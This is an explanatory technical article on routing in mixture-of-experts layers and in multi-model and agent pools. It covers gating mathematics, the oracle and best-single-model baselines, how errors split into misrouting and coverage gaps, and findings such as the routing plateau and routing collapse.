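# Routing failures and coverage gaps in mixture-of-experts and multi-model AI systems

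## How routers divide work among experts

Many AI systems contain several components, called experts, and leave most of them unused on any given input. A router, which can be a fixed rule or a learned component, picks the expert or experts that will process the input. This saves computation and lets experts specialize. It also adds a way to fail, because the result depends on the router's choice as well as on the experts.

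Routing happens at three scales. Inside a single mixture-of-experts (MoE) neural network, a router sends each token (a word or a fragment of one) to a few small sub-networks. In a system with several complete language models, a router selects the model that will answer a user's query. Larger systems also route whole tasks, each to an agent (a model that works through several steps with tools), a single tool or an outside service. Engineers use the same words at all three scales, but an "expert" at one scale has little in common with an "expert" at another.

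### Origins

The idea of routing work among experts dates from 1991, when Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues published *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. When one network learns several subtasks, the corrections for one disturb the weights that serve the others. To reduce this interference, they proposed using several expert networks and a "gating network" that sets each expert's share of the work in each case. Today's routers descend from this gating network. The test used measurements of four vowels from 75 speakers, and each expert could draw only a straight line through the data. Without being told how to split the work, some experts learned to separate one pair of overlapping vowels and others learned to separate the second pair. The mixtures matched ordinary networks at 90% accuracy on new speakers and needed about half as many passes through the training data. Each mixture had four or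 eight experts, but in every run only two or three ended up with more than a negligible share of the work.

In this early design every expert usually ran on every input, so computation grew in proportion to the number of experts. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, avoided this by running only the few highest-scoring experts, chosen separately at each position in the text. They kept four experts active and raised the number available to as many as 4,096. At roughly constant computation, the largest model's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 24% lower than that of comparable ordinary models. They also found that the gating network kept choosing the same few experts, because the chosen experts trained faster and were then chosen even more often, so they added a penalty for uneven use.

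*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the designs that followed. GShard put mixture-of-experts layers into a Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with two experts per token and more than 600 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Switch Transformer used only one expert per token. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, brought the design to openly downloadable models, with eight large experts per layer. Later designers split the experts into many smaller ones, so that a router could combine them more finely with the same amount of computation.

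### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A Transformer is a stack of layers. Each has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. In most or all layers, an MoE model replaces the feed-forward step with $N$ parallel experts and a small router ahead of them.

Let $x$ be the vector (a list of numbers) that represents one token as it enters the layer. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, give the form that most open models share. The router multiplies $x$ by a learned table of weights and adds a learned offset, which yields one score per expert:

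$$s = W x + b$$

Top-k routing then keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Only those experts run. A softmax turns their scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts return:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}, \qquad h = \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

In a toy example with four experts and $k = 2$, a token has the vector $x = (1, 2)$ and the offsets are zero.

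| Expert | Router weights | Score | Runs? | Expert's output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.5) | 2.0 | yes | (0.4, −1.0) | 0.731 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.0) | 0.5 | no | none | 0 |
| 3 | (−1.0, 1.0) | 1.0 | yes | (2.0, 1.0) | 0.269 |
| 4 | (1.0, −1.0) | −1.0 | no | none | 0 |

Expert 1 scores $1.0 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2.0$, and the other scores are calculated the same way. Experts 1 and 3 score highest, so the router selects them. Since $e^{2.0} \approx 7.389$ and $e^{1.0} \approx 2.718$, their weights are $7.389/10.107 = 0.731$ and $2.718/10.107 = 0.269$. The layer's output is $0.731 \times (0.4, -1.0) + 0.269 \times (2.0, 1.0)$, or about $(0.83, -0.46)$. The model adds this vector to $x$ and passes the sum on. At the next MoE layer, another router with its own weights selects the experts.

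The weights depend only on the difference between the winning scores. If experts 1 and 3 had scored 12 and 11, or −3 and −4 with the others lower still, the weights would again be 0.731 and 0.269. The weights therefore compare the chosen experts only with each other and don't indicate whether any of the four suits the token. They always add up to 1, and the layer always produces an output.

Real routers vary the basic method. In Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the router computes 896 scores per token and uses a sigmoid function to map each to a value between 0 and 1. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the router then adds a correction specific to each expert, selects the top 16, and rescales their sigmoid scores without the correction. Li describes such corrections as one way to even out the load, so an expert may be chosen partly because it has been idle. Two additional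 "shared" experts process every token regardless of the router's selections.

MoE's appeal is economic. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls it the main way production systems separate a model's capacity from its running cost, and gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token. Newer models activate a much smaller share. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* describes an American model that runs 4 of its 256 experts per token. Hugging Face's model card *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, has 42 billion active out of 816 billion, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026).

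| Model | Experts per layer | Run per token | Total parameters | Active parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 47 billion | about 13 billion | Li; *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 4 | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | Yoon and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | Yoon and colleagues |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | 256 | 4 | about 400 billion | about 13 billion | The Decoder |
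| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | Li |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16, plus 2 shared | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Hugging Face |

These counts make it hard to say which choice is right. A Mixtral router picks one of 28 possible pairs of experts. The router in each of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 48 layers picks one of about 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight. Kimi K3 has 92 MoE layers, and its routers make 1,472 expert selections for each token. People could not label the correct selections and do not try to. The router learns with the rest of the model, from errors in predicting the next token.

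### Across a pool of models

A router over a pool works on a far smaller menu, perhaps two models or a dozen, and decides once per query. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, split most such routers into a predictor and a selector. For each query $q$ and each model $m$, the predictor estimates the chance $\hat{p}_m$ that the model will answer correctly. The selector takes the model with the highest estimate, or, where money matters, the highest value of

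$$U_m = (1 - \lambda)\,\hat{p}_m - \lambda\,\tilde{c}_m$$

Here $\tilde{c}_m$ is the model's cost on a common scale, and the operator sets $\lambda$ between 0 (only accuracy counts) and 1 (only cost counts). Suppose a small model has an estimated 0.70 chance of answering correctly and a cost of 0.05, while a large model has a chance of 0.85 and a cost of 0.60. With $\lambda = 0$, the query goes to the large model. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the small model scores 0.475 and the large one 0.415, so the query goes to the small model despite its lower estimated chance of success. A wrong answer on that query may therefore result from the operator's choice of $\lambda$, even though the router worked as intended.

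Prediction is the difficult part of routing, and engineers have built predictors in many ways. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) survey the field in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*. One early method finds the most similar past queries and checks which models answered them correctly. IRT-Router, which borrows from educational testing, estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each query, then combines these into a probability of success. RouteLLM chooses between one strong and one weak model, and its training data come largely from people who compared pairs of chatbot answers and marked the better one. Training on these preferences changes what the router learns, because people can prefer an answer that is wrong.

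All of these one-shot routers choose a model before any model has produced text. A cascade first gives the query to a small, cheap model, estimates the quality of its answer, and escalates to a larger model only if the estimate is too low. A cascade can therefore base its decision on an actual answer, which a one-shot router cannot, but it has to run the small model on every query. If the small model costs 1 unit per query and the large one 10, and 30% of queries escalate, the average cost is 4 units, compared with 3.7 for a one-shot router that made the same split. A cascade also depends on its quality check, because a fluent wrong answer that passes the check reaches the user. Moslem and Kelleher observe that production systems often combine the two methods.

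Systems that route among adapters fall between the MoE layer and the pool. Adapters are small sets of extra weights trained for particular tasks on top of one shared base model. Moslem and Kelleher describe several systems that retrieve the adapters closest to a query and blend them, much as an MoE layer blends its experts.

### Across agents, tools and services

Where the experts are agents or tools, the router is often a language model. It reads the task and a short description of each available expert, then names the one to call. A travel assistant might pass a request to a flight-search service, a calendar tool or a refunds agent. The expert may return text or take an action, such as booking a seat or changing a record. When it takes an action, a wrong choice by the router can have effects that a second attempt does not undo. One request may also need several routing decisions in a row,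 each based on the result of the previous call.

### What counts as a specialist

The experts in an MoE model begin as interchangeable networks and specialise because the router sends them different tokens. Training does not assign them fields such as mathematics, medicine or law, though people often picture them that way. Shazeer and colleagues found that their experts specialised "based on syntax and semantics", so an expert's specialty may be a grammatical pattern or a topic.

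Some experts are more relevant than others to fields such as mathematics or medicine. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) introduces ExpertLens, a method that searches a trained model for experts relevant to a chosen field. In Kimi-VL, a model for text and images, it selected 560 experts for mathematics, 301 for medicine and 349 for remote sensing. Training only those experts further gave an average accuracy of 48.0% across the three fields, compared with 47.4% for retraining the whole model and 45.0% for training randomly selected experts on the same budget. The selection therefore captured a real difference between experts, but it beat random selection by only three points, and each "specialist" is a group of several hundred sub-networks that researchers identified after training.

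Experts in an MoE layer also return vectors. In the toy case, expert 1's output (0.4, −1.0) only adjusts the token's representation before later layers process it. This output is neither right nor wrong, so nobody can test the expert by asking it questions and grading its answers. To judge a choice of experts, Yoon and colleagues swap in another set of the same size, run the rest of the model, and compare the probabilities the model assigns with each set to the next token of a solution verified as correct.

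In a pool of models, "specialist" is closer to its ordinary meaning and refers to a model that does better than the others on some kind of query. Each model answers in full, so testers can measure this by scoring its answers by subject. The results apply to that particular pool and may not match the models' labels. For example, a large general model can answer medical questions better than a small one trained on medical text. Among agents, "specialist" usually describes a role. A legal-research agent may run on the same language model as the other agents and differ from them only in its instructions and its access to a database of cases.

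### The oracle router and the best single model

Two reference points help in judging a router over a pool. The best single model is the one with the highest average accuracy, used for every query, and it serves as the baseline. The oracle router is imaginary: it sees every model's result first and picks a correct one whenever there is one, which makes it the upper bound. If $Y_{i,m}$ is 1 when model $m$ answers query $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, then over $N$ queries

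$$A_{\text{best}} = \max_m \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_{i,m}, \qquad A_{\text{oracle}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_m Y_{i,m}$$

The formulas differ only in whether the maximum is taken once for the whole query set or separately for each query. Suppose there are ten queries. Model A answers queries 1 to 7 correctly, model B answers 1 to 4, 8 and 9, and model C answers 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. The best single model is A, at 70%, while the oracle, which picks the best model for each query, reaches 90%. A router that picked at random would average 60%, which is worse than sending every query to A. To beat A, a router must gain more correct answers on queries 8 and 9 than it loses on queries 1 to 7. No router can get query 10 right, because all three models answer it incorrectly.

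Moslem and Kelleher conclude that well-designed routers outperform the most powerful individual models. But in *The Routing Plateau*, Lu and colleagues cite a finding from the benchmark LLMRouterBench that many recent routers, including commercial ones, do not reliably beat a simple baseline. On their own benchmark of nine models, the oracle reaches 82.7% and the leading routers reach about 68.4%.

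Some of that gap could be luck. If nine models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right about 92% of the time, and those questions would count as correct for the oracle even though no model knew the answer. Lu and colleagues checked for this by sampling ten answers per model and scoring the majority answer. Oracle accuracy fell only to 81.7%, so chance explains little of the gap on that benchmark.

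Neither the oracle nor the best single model applies neatly to the other settings. An oracle over agents would have to let every agent carry out the task, including any bookings it involves. In an MoE layer, trying all 1.4 trillion sets of experts on one token is infeasible. Yoon and colleagues instead sample 32 alternatives to the router's own choice, and the best of those 33 gives only a lower bound on what an oracle could achieve. An MoE layer also has no best single model, because an expert cannot answer anything outside its network.

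## Telling a wrong choice from a missing specialist

When a system with a router gives a wrong answer, either another expert in the pool would have answered correctly or none would have. The user sees the same wrong answer in both cases, but the repairs differ. Improving the router won't help if the pool has no suitable expert, and adding one will help only if the router picks it.

### The two failures

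Hao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RACER*, write $G(x)$ for the set of models in a pool that answer query $x$ correctly. These are the competent experts for $x$, and the set may be empty. If $r(x)$ is the expert that the router picks, there are three possible outcomes:

- **Success:** $r(x)$ belongs to $G(x)$.
- **Misrouting:** $G(x)$ is not empty, but $r(x)$ lies outside it.
- **Coverage gap:** $G(x)$ is empty, so every choice fails.

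In the ten-query example above, $G(6)$ contains only model A, $G(8)$ contains B and C, and $G(10)$ is empty. A router that sends query 8 to A misroutes it. Query 10 is a coverage gap wherever the router sends it.

Definitions of misrouting vary. Hao and colleagues use the term for any choice outside $G(x)$, even when $G(x)$ is empty. Limiting the term to cases where $G(x)$ is not empty separates wrong choices from missing specialists, and the two problems need different fixes.

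$G(x)$ depends on both the query and the pool of models. Only model B answers query 9, so without B that query becomes a coverage gap. The set also depends on the prompt, the limit on answer length and the grading. Finding it requires running every model in the pool on the query and grading all the results, so a single wrong answer in a log is not enough. Researchers therefore measure it on test sets.

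### Splitting the error

The oracle router succeeds exactly when $G(x)$ is not empty, so its accuracy is the share of queries with at least one competent expert. A real router succeeds on some of those queries and on no others. Its total error therefore splits into two parts:

$$1 - A_{\text{router}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{coverage gaps}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{router}})}_{\text{misrouting}}$$

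Sending all ten queries to model A gives an error of 30%, of which 10 points are coverage and 20 are misrouting.

To reduce errors caused by coverage gaps, engineers have to change the pool by adding an expert, training an existing one further, or bringing in a person. Otherwise, the system can abstain, which avoids a wrong answer but leaves the query unanswered. To reduce errors caused by misrouting, engineers can improve the router, or run several experts and choose among their answers.

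Adding an expert may not improve accuracy by itself. Suppose engineers add a model D that answers only query 10. Oracle accuracy rises to 100%, but if the router still sends everything to A, the system stays at 70%. The coverage part of the error falls from 10 points to zero, and the misrouting part rises from 20 to 30.

On published benchmarks, misrouting usually accounts for more of the error than coverage gaps do. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports average scores on LLMRouterBench of 71.9% for the best router and 91.6% for the oracle, which leaves about 8 points of coverage error and 20 points of misrouting. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and 21 datasets, also attributes the gap mainly to routers that miss the right model. But better routers have been hard to build. Lu and colleagues found that routers with very different designs level off at about the same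 accuracy.

The balance changes with the kind of question. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a pool fails on the same question, which is the coverage part under another name. Here are his results on three tests, with the best single model standing in for the router:

| Test | Models | Questions | Best single model | Oracle | Coverage part | Misrouting part |
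|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2 points | 11.2 points |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9 points | 9.6 points |
| Multiple-choice science (GPQA-Diamond) | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% | 0 points | 15.4 points |

The coverage figures rest on few questions. All the models failed on the same 17 mathematics problems and the same 5 programming problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the programming figure runs from 2.6% to 17.6%. The zero for science comes from multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess the right answer.

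### Fourteen models, 294 questions, two runs

*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, August 2026) allows a more detailed split. It tested 14 models from seven companies on 294 questions covering seven task types: knowledge, arithmetic, following instructions, extracting data, calling tools, recognising that no tool fits, and coding. Each type had 14 questions per language, in Korean, English and Hindi, and most of the questions were machine translations from English. The test used fixed rules to mark every answer right or wrong.

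Lee then reran the whole test unchanged. He had turned off random sampling and fixed the random seed, yet 221 of the 4,116 model-question results (5.37%) flipped, 115 from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right. One model had no flips and another had 32.

Because of these flips, Lee's main count credits a model with a question only if it was right in both runs. The three counts compare as follows:

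| Questions | First run | Second run | Right in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by the best single model | 249 | 252 | 245 |
| Solved only by another model | 31 | 25 | 29 |
| Solved by no model | 14 | 17 | 20 |

On the strict count, always using the best single model (Claude Opus 5) gives 49 errors, of which 29 are misrouting and 20 are coverage gaps. Six of those gaps are less clear-cut, because some model in the pool answered correctly in the first run but failed to repeat it. The pool solved 280 questions in that run and only 274 on the strict count.

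Lee next asked how much of the misrouting a very simple router could remove. He used a fixed table that assigns one model to each task type, regardless of the question. It recovers 21 of the 29 misrouted questions. Seven of the remaining eight are coding problems. Choosing a separate model for each language within each task type recovers two more.

Lee's final table gives up some accuracy for a lower price. He generally chose the cheaper model when a more expensive one's lead did not hold in both runs. This table solves 262 questions at $3.33 per run, compared with 245 at $7.69 for Claude Opus 5. Its 32 errors are the same 20 coverage gaps plus 12 misrouted questions.

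These results probably overstate how well the tables perform. Lee chose the models and scored the tables on the same 294 questions, with none held out. Each choice in the final table rests on 14 questions, so some models will have been chosen by chance, and the data don't show how the table would do on new questions. The questions for each task type also come from a single source, so the table may have matched models to features of a dataset instead of to a kind of task. Lee says his design cannot separate the two.

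LLMRouterBench gives a reason to doubt that the result generalises. Its best single model scores 68.0%, choosing the best model for each dataset in hindsight scores 73.1%, and the oracle scores 91.6%. Choosing by dataset therefore recovers about 22% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle, compared with 72% for Lee's table by task type. The pools and questions differ, and LLMRouterBench's oracle may include more lucky answers, so the comparison doesn't show which figure is typical. It does show that a fixed table can leave most of the gap.

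The misrouting count also depends on the baseline. Lee tried ten scoring rules, including separate rankings for each language, and five different models ranked as the best single model under at least one of them. The coverage count depends instead on what counts as solving a question.

### A model that is right half the time

The definition of $G(x)$ assumes that a model either can or cannot answer a question. But many models pick their words partly at random, so the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose two models are each right half the time on some question. With the same models and the same router, the question looks like a coverage gap if both models fail, and like misrouting if only the router's choice fails.

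Teng-Ruei Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, replaces the yes-or-no judgement with a probability $p_m$ that model $m$ answers correctly. Two quantities follow for each question:

$$R = \max_m p_m, \qquad U = 1 - \prod_m (1 - p_m)$$

$R$ is the highest chance of a right answer that any router can achieve if it must choose one model before any of them answers. $U$ is the chance that at least one model is right when all of them answer independently. For the two models above, $R$ is 0.5 and $U$ is 0.75. With ten models that are each right 10% of the time, an oracle that chooses after seeing every answer would score 65% ($U$ = 0.65), but no real router could beat 10% ($R$ = 0.10).

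If $q$ is the router's own chance of success, the error now has three parts:

$$1 - q = (1 - U) + (U - R) + (R - q)$$

The last part is avoidable misrouting. The middle part comes from random variation between attempts, and a better router cannot remove it. A system could recover some of it by running several models and checking their answers, but this would take more compute. The formula for $U$ also assumes that the models succeed or fail independently. If the two models that are each right half the time always succeeded on the same attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer would stay at 0.5, and if they always succeeded on different attempts, it would be 1.

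Teng-Ruei Chen estimated these quantities from 30 stored answers per question by each of 11 open models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Average $R$ | Average $U - R$ | Some model right all 30 times | No model ever right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 500 | 98.98% | 0.37 points | 485 | 0 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 500 | 87.71% | 3.54 points | 372 | 10 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | 82.69% | 5.10 points | 117 | 5 |

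The yes-or-no version of $G(x)$ works well for school arithmetic, where 485 of 500 questions had at least one model that was right on every attempt. It works less well for graduate science. On 76 of the 198 science questions, the best model for that question was right on some attempts and wrong on others. Only five of the science questions never got a correct answer from any of the 11 models.

Small samples add another error. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, define the oracle router by each model's expected score on a question, which researchers can only estimate from a few attempts. Picking the model with the highest estimate favours models that happened to do well in those attempts. In tests of 21 models on 16 benchmarks, with ten attempts per question, this inflated estimates of oracle accuracy by up to 8.7%. Overestimating oracle accuracy makes some of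 the coverage gap look like misrouting.

A team can keep the yes-or-no definition by setting a standard, such as nine correct answers in ten attempts or Lee's rule of two out of two. A higher standard leaves $G(x)$ empty for more questions, which raises the coverage part.

### Lucky guesses

Guessing on multiple-choice questions raises the oracle's score, as the earlier case of nine guessing models showed, and so it also distorts the split. With five independent guessers and four options, the chance that at least one is right is

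$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^5 \approx 0.76$$

If five models guess independently on many four-option questions, oracle accuracy would be about 76%, although no model is competent on any of them. A router choosing among these models would score 25%. Splitting the errors by oracle accuracy would then attribute 24 points to coverage and 51 to misrouting, although the whole 75 points is a coverage problem. Larger pools make this mistake worse. With 20 guessing models, oracle accuracy reaches 99.7%.

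To test the effect of answer format, Josef Chen took 79 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA-Diamond and asked them again without the options. At least one model had answered each question correctly with the options, but without them every model failed on 10 of the 79 (12.7%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Guessing probably explains only part of the change. Options also help a model with partial knowledge, because it can rule out bad answers or check its own result against the list. The grading changed too, since a panel of five language models judged the free-response answers, while the multiple-choice answers only had to match a letter. Even so, the zero coverage gap for multiple-choice science doesn't mean that the pool has an expert for everything in the test.

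Repeating the question removes some of the luck. If the five guessers had to be right twice, guessing afresh each time, the chance that at least one would pass would fall from 76% to 28%. But a model may lean towards the same option whenever it is unsure, and then a lucky answer will be right on every repeat. Lee's two runs are therefore a weak check, especially as random sampling was turned off. The problem is smaller in his test because only the 42 knowledge questions were multiple choice. Changing the order of the options between attempts, or removing them, is a stricter check.

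### Gaps created by grading

Faulty grading can make a coverage gap look larger or smaller than it is. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, ran four models from Google's Gemma 4 family on 51,689 queries and used one of the four to grade all the answers. For 17.0% of the queries, no model earned full marks, which is a large coverage gap if the grades are correct.

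Some of the measured failures came from the test itself. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the length limit cut off 65% of responses, some after the model had found the right answer. Other answers were in a form the scoring program could not read. The grader was also unreliable. It gave full marks to 58.3% of the largest model's MMLU answers, although that model chose the correct letter in 82.1% of the answers the scoring program could read.

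On MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, the grader gave credit for fluent medical prose that ended in the wrong letter. By its scores, all the models failed on only 3.0% of the questions. Garg and Sagtani put the figure at about 16.7% after comparing the answers with the key. That corrected figure is an upper bound on the share that no model could answer, because it is the error rate of the largest model alone, and a smaller model may have answered some of those questions correctly.

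Before adding a specialist to close a gap, a team should read a sample of the failed answers. Raising the limit on answer length or fixing the scoring program may close part of the gap without a new specialist.

### Questions with no answer

Some questions ask for something that doesn't exist, such as the name of the fifth person to walk on Mars. If the grader accepts "nobody has walked on Mars", every model that gives that answer is competent, and a router that picks a model that invents a name has misrouted the question. If the grader accepts only a name, $G(x)$ is empty for every possible pool.

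Lee's test includes 42 similar questions, each asking for something that none of the available tools can do. The correct response is to call no tool. A model earns the point for making no call, even for a bad reason, so it can also pass these questions by luck.

Hao and colleagues handle empty sets by adding a "null" model to the pool. When no real model is competent, the null model is the correct choice, and choosing it means abstaining. Every query then has a correct choice, but the router can also err by abstaining when a competent expert exists or by choosing an expert when all of them will fail. The null model covers both unanswerable questions and questions that are too difficult for the current pool. A team deciding which specialists to add has to separate the two, because no new specialist will help with unanswerable questions.

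### Questions that need two experts

Suppose a nurse asks for a drug dose that depends on a patient's weight and kidney function. A pharmacology model picks the right formula but makes an arithmetic mistake, while a mathematics model calculates correctly from the wrong formula. Neither model is competent on the whole question, so $G(x)$ is empty and the failure counts as a coverage gap, even though the pool has both of the skills needed to answer. Some boundary queries, which draw on more than one expert's domain, fail in this way.

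The definition can be widened so that $G(x)$ contains the combinations of experts that would succeed together, rather than single experts. A top-k layer inside an MoE model already needs this version, because its router always chooses a set. A pool of complete models also needs a way to combine the work, because picking or voting between the two finished answers cannot help when both are wrong. Josef Chen's limit on oracle accuracy applies only to systems that return one of the models' own answers, so a system that merges partial work can exceed it.

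For agents, it is often easier to divide the task and apply the original definition to each step. The pharmacology agent can choose the formula, and the mathematics agent can evaluate it. If the router sends the whole question to either one, the dose comes out wrong because nobody divided the task, and dividing it is a better first repair than buying a third model.

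## Why routers choose the wrong model

A router must predict which model in its pool will answer a query correctly before any of them generates a response. It can infer the topic and format from the query's text, but it is much harder to tell whether a particular model will make a mistake. For example, "What is the sum of the first 100 positive integers?" and "What is the sum of the first 100 prime numbers?" are worded almost identically, but the first needs only a simple formula, while the second needs a long calculation in which a weaker model can easily make an error. A router that relies on wording and topic would treat the two questions alike.

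The training data add a statistical problem. Most benchmarks hold one graded answer per model and query, so the router never sees a model's chance of success and has to estimate it from similar queries. Suppose that on some kind of query model A succeeds 80% of the time and model B 75%. If their errors are independent and the router looks at 100 similar past queries, the standard error of the estimated difference is

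$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.25}{100}} \approx 0.059$$

With 100 past queries, the standard error is about 0.06. Model A's true advantage of 0.05 over model B is smaller than that, so the router will rank B above A about one time in five. With 750 past queries, the standard error falls to about 0.022, but the extra 650 are less similar to the new query, so they are weaker evidence of which model will handle it better.

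### The routing plateau

In June 2026, Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Most turn the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and then apply a rule to it. The researchers paired the methods with up to six encoders (the models that produce embeddings) and tuned each pairing on separate validation queries. The simplest serious contender was nearest-neighbour routing (kNN), which picks the model that did best on the most similar past queries.

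| Benchmark | Models in pool | Best method | kNN | Spread of top five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.39% | 80.39% | 0.04 points |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.38% | 68.36% | 0.07 points |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.51% | 67.16% | 0.52 points |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.12% | 82.08% | 0.23 points |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 86.85% | 86.78% | 0.21 points |

The top five methods' average benchmark scores are within 0.22 points of each other, and the differences are not statistically significant. kNN ranks in the top three everywhere. But even the best configurations score 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle router. Lu and colleagues call this shared level of performance the routing plateau. *LLMRouterBench* shows much the same pattern with a different pool. Its leading methods, including some that involve no neural network training, score about equally well.

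Two routers on the plateau often choose different models, and may do so on as many as 70% of queries, but their accuracy typically differs by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The gap is small because one router's extra successes largely cancel out the other's. On Nine-by-30k, exactly one router succeeded in 14.5% of a typical pair's disagreements, but the net advantage to either router was 1.1 points.

Most of the lost accuracy comes from queries that few models can solve. On Nine-by-30k, Lu and colleagues call a query hard if at most three of the nine models get it right, and judging by their figures, they exclude queries that no model solves. Hard queries make up 14% of that benchmark but account for 64.8% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. Across all five benchmarks, they account for 53.3% to 80.7% of the gap. On Nine-by-30k, kNN finds a correct model for 34% of the hard queries. A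 random pick would succeed on somewhere between 11% and 33% of them, so kNN improves little on chance, and the learned routers do no better than kNN.

Routers seem to choose the wrong model because they mostly learn which models are good overall. On hard queries, their choices barely change and they still favour the models with the best average record, even though the correct answers are spread more evenly across the pool. Their scores for pairs of models also suggest this. When one model answers a query correctly and another doesn't, kNN gives the correct model the higher score in 66.5% of such pairs on Nine-by-30k, and the other routers do so in 63.7% to 66.7%, compared with 50% by chance.

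The error split from the previous section shows how much is at stake. The oracle reaches 82.7% on Nine-by-30k and the best router 68.4%, so

$$31.6 = \underbrace{17.3}_{\text{coverage gaps}} + \underbrace{14.3}_{\text{misrouting}}$$

in percentage points. Some tasks give partial credit, so these are shares of the total score and only roughly shares of queries. With the oracle's majority-vote score of 81.7%, and the router's score unchanged, the split becomes 18.3 and 13.3. Either way, coverage gaps cause more than half of the error, the reverse of the result on LLMRouterBench.

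Lu and colleagues then tested whether better training would help. They expanded the benchmark tenfold, which raised the number of training queries from 23,027 to 302,371, tripled the encoder's size, and fine-tuned the encoder with eight of the routers. More data alone added 0.47 points, fine-tuning the encoder added 0.42, and the larger encoder added 0.13. All three together added 1.24 points on average, which cut the gap due to misrouting from about 14.5 points to 13.3. kNN, with more data and the larger encoder but no fine-tuning, matched the eight trained routers' average of 69.38%.

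Two-thirds of the test queries come from reading comprehension and question answering, where the best router trails the oracle by 15.6 points. The gap is smaller in mathematics (6.5 points) and general knowledge (10.5 points), but the leading routers perform similarly to one another in all these areas. All these methods use only the query as input, with no information about how any model approaches it. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers partial answers as well.

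### Near-ties and routing collapse

A router with weak information about a query tends to choose the strongest model. Lai and Ye study this preference in *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026), and called it routing collapse in an earlier version of the work. According to Moslem and Kelleher, they found that routers that predict a score for each model choose the most expensive one more often as the budget grows, even when a cheaper model would be good enough. This pattern appeared on two benchmarks and in several well-known designs, including IRT-Router.

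Routers are trained to predict each model's score accurately, but their choice depends only on which predicted score is highest. Suppose three models have true chances of 0.82, 0.83 and 0.83 of answering a query correctly, at costs of 1, 4 and 20. The router predicts 0.81, 0.82 and 0.84. Every prediction is within 0.01 of the truth, yet the router picks the model that costs 20, which is only one percentage point more likely to be right than the cheapest. A spending limit of 4 would have excluded that model. With a higher limit, small errors tip near-ties towards it, probably because a router that can't infer much from the query relies on each model's average record, and the strongest model has the best one.

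*RLCascadeRouter* (2026) proves that a router with lower prediction error can make a worse decision. For example, if two models are worth 0.70 and 0.60 on a query, a router that predicts 0.64 and 0.66 is off by only 0.06 on each but chooses the worse model, while one that predicts 0.50 and 0.40 is off by 0.20 on each but chooses the better one. Falling prediction error during training is therefore weak evidence that routing is improving.

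A router that favors the strongest model overspends when a weaker one would also have answered correctly, but this isn't misrouting because the answer is still right. It misroutes when the strongest model fails on a query that a weaker one would have answered correctly. Moslem and Kelleher point out that most methods combine accuracy and cost into one number, so an expensive correct answer and a cheap wrong one can receive equally bad scores.

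The plateau results show signs of collapse. On Nine-by-30k, TagRouter and IRT-Router both score exactly 67.34% with several encoders. A router that sent every query to the same model would get the same score with any encoder. If 67.34% is the score of the best single model, the best of the 21 methods gains only about one of the roughly 15 points that an oracle could gain over that model.

Researchers have proposed fixes for two suspected causes. Lai and Ye's router, EquiRouter, learns to rank the models directly and prefers the cheaper one when two are about equally useful, which should save money. In tests by Lu and colleagues, however, it performed about as well as kNN. Its average accuracy was 76.79%, against 76.95% for kNN, and its combined score for accuracy and cost on Nine-by-30k was 26.36, against 26.34.

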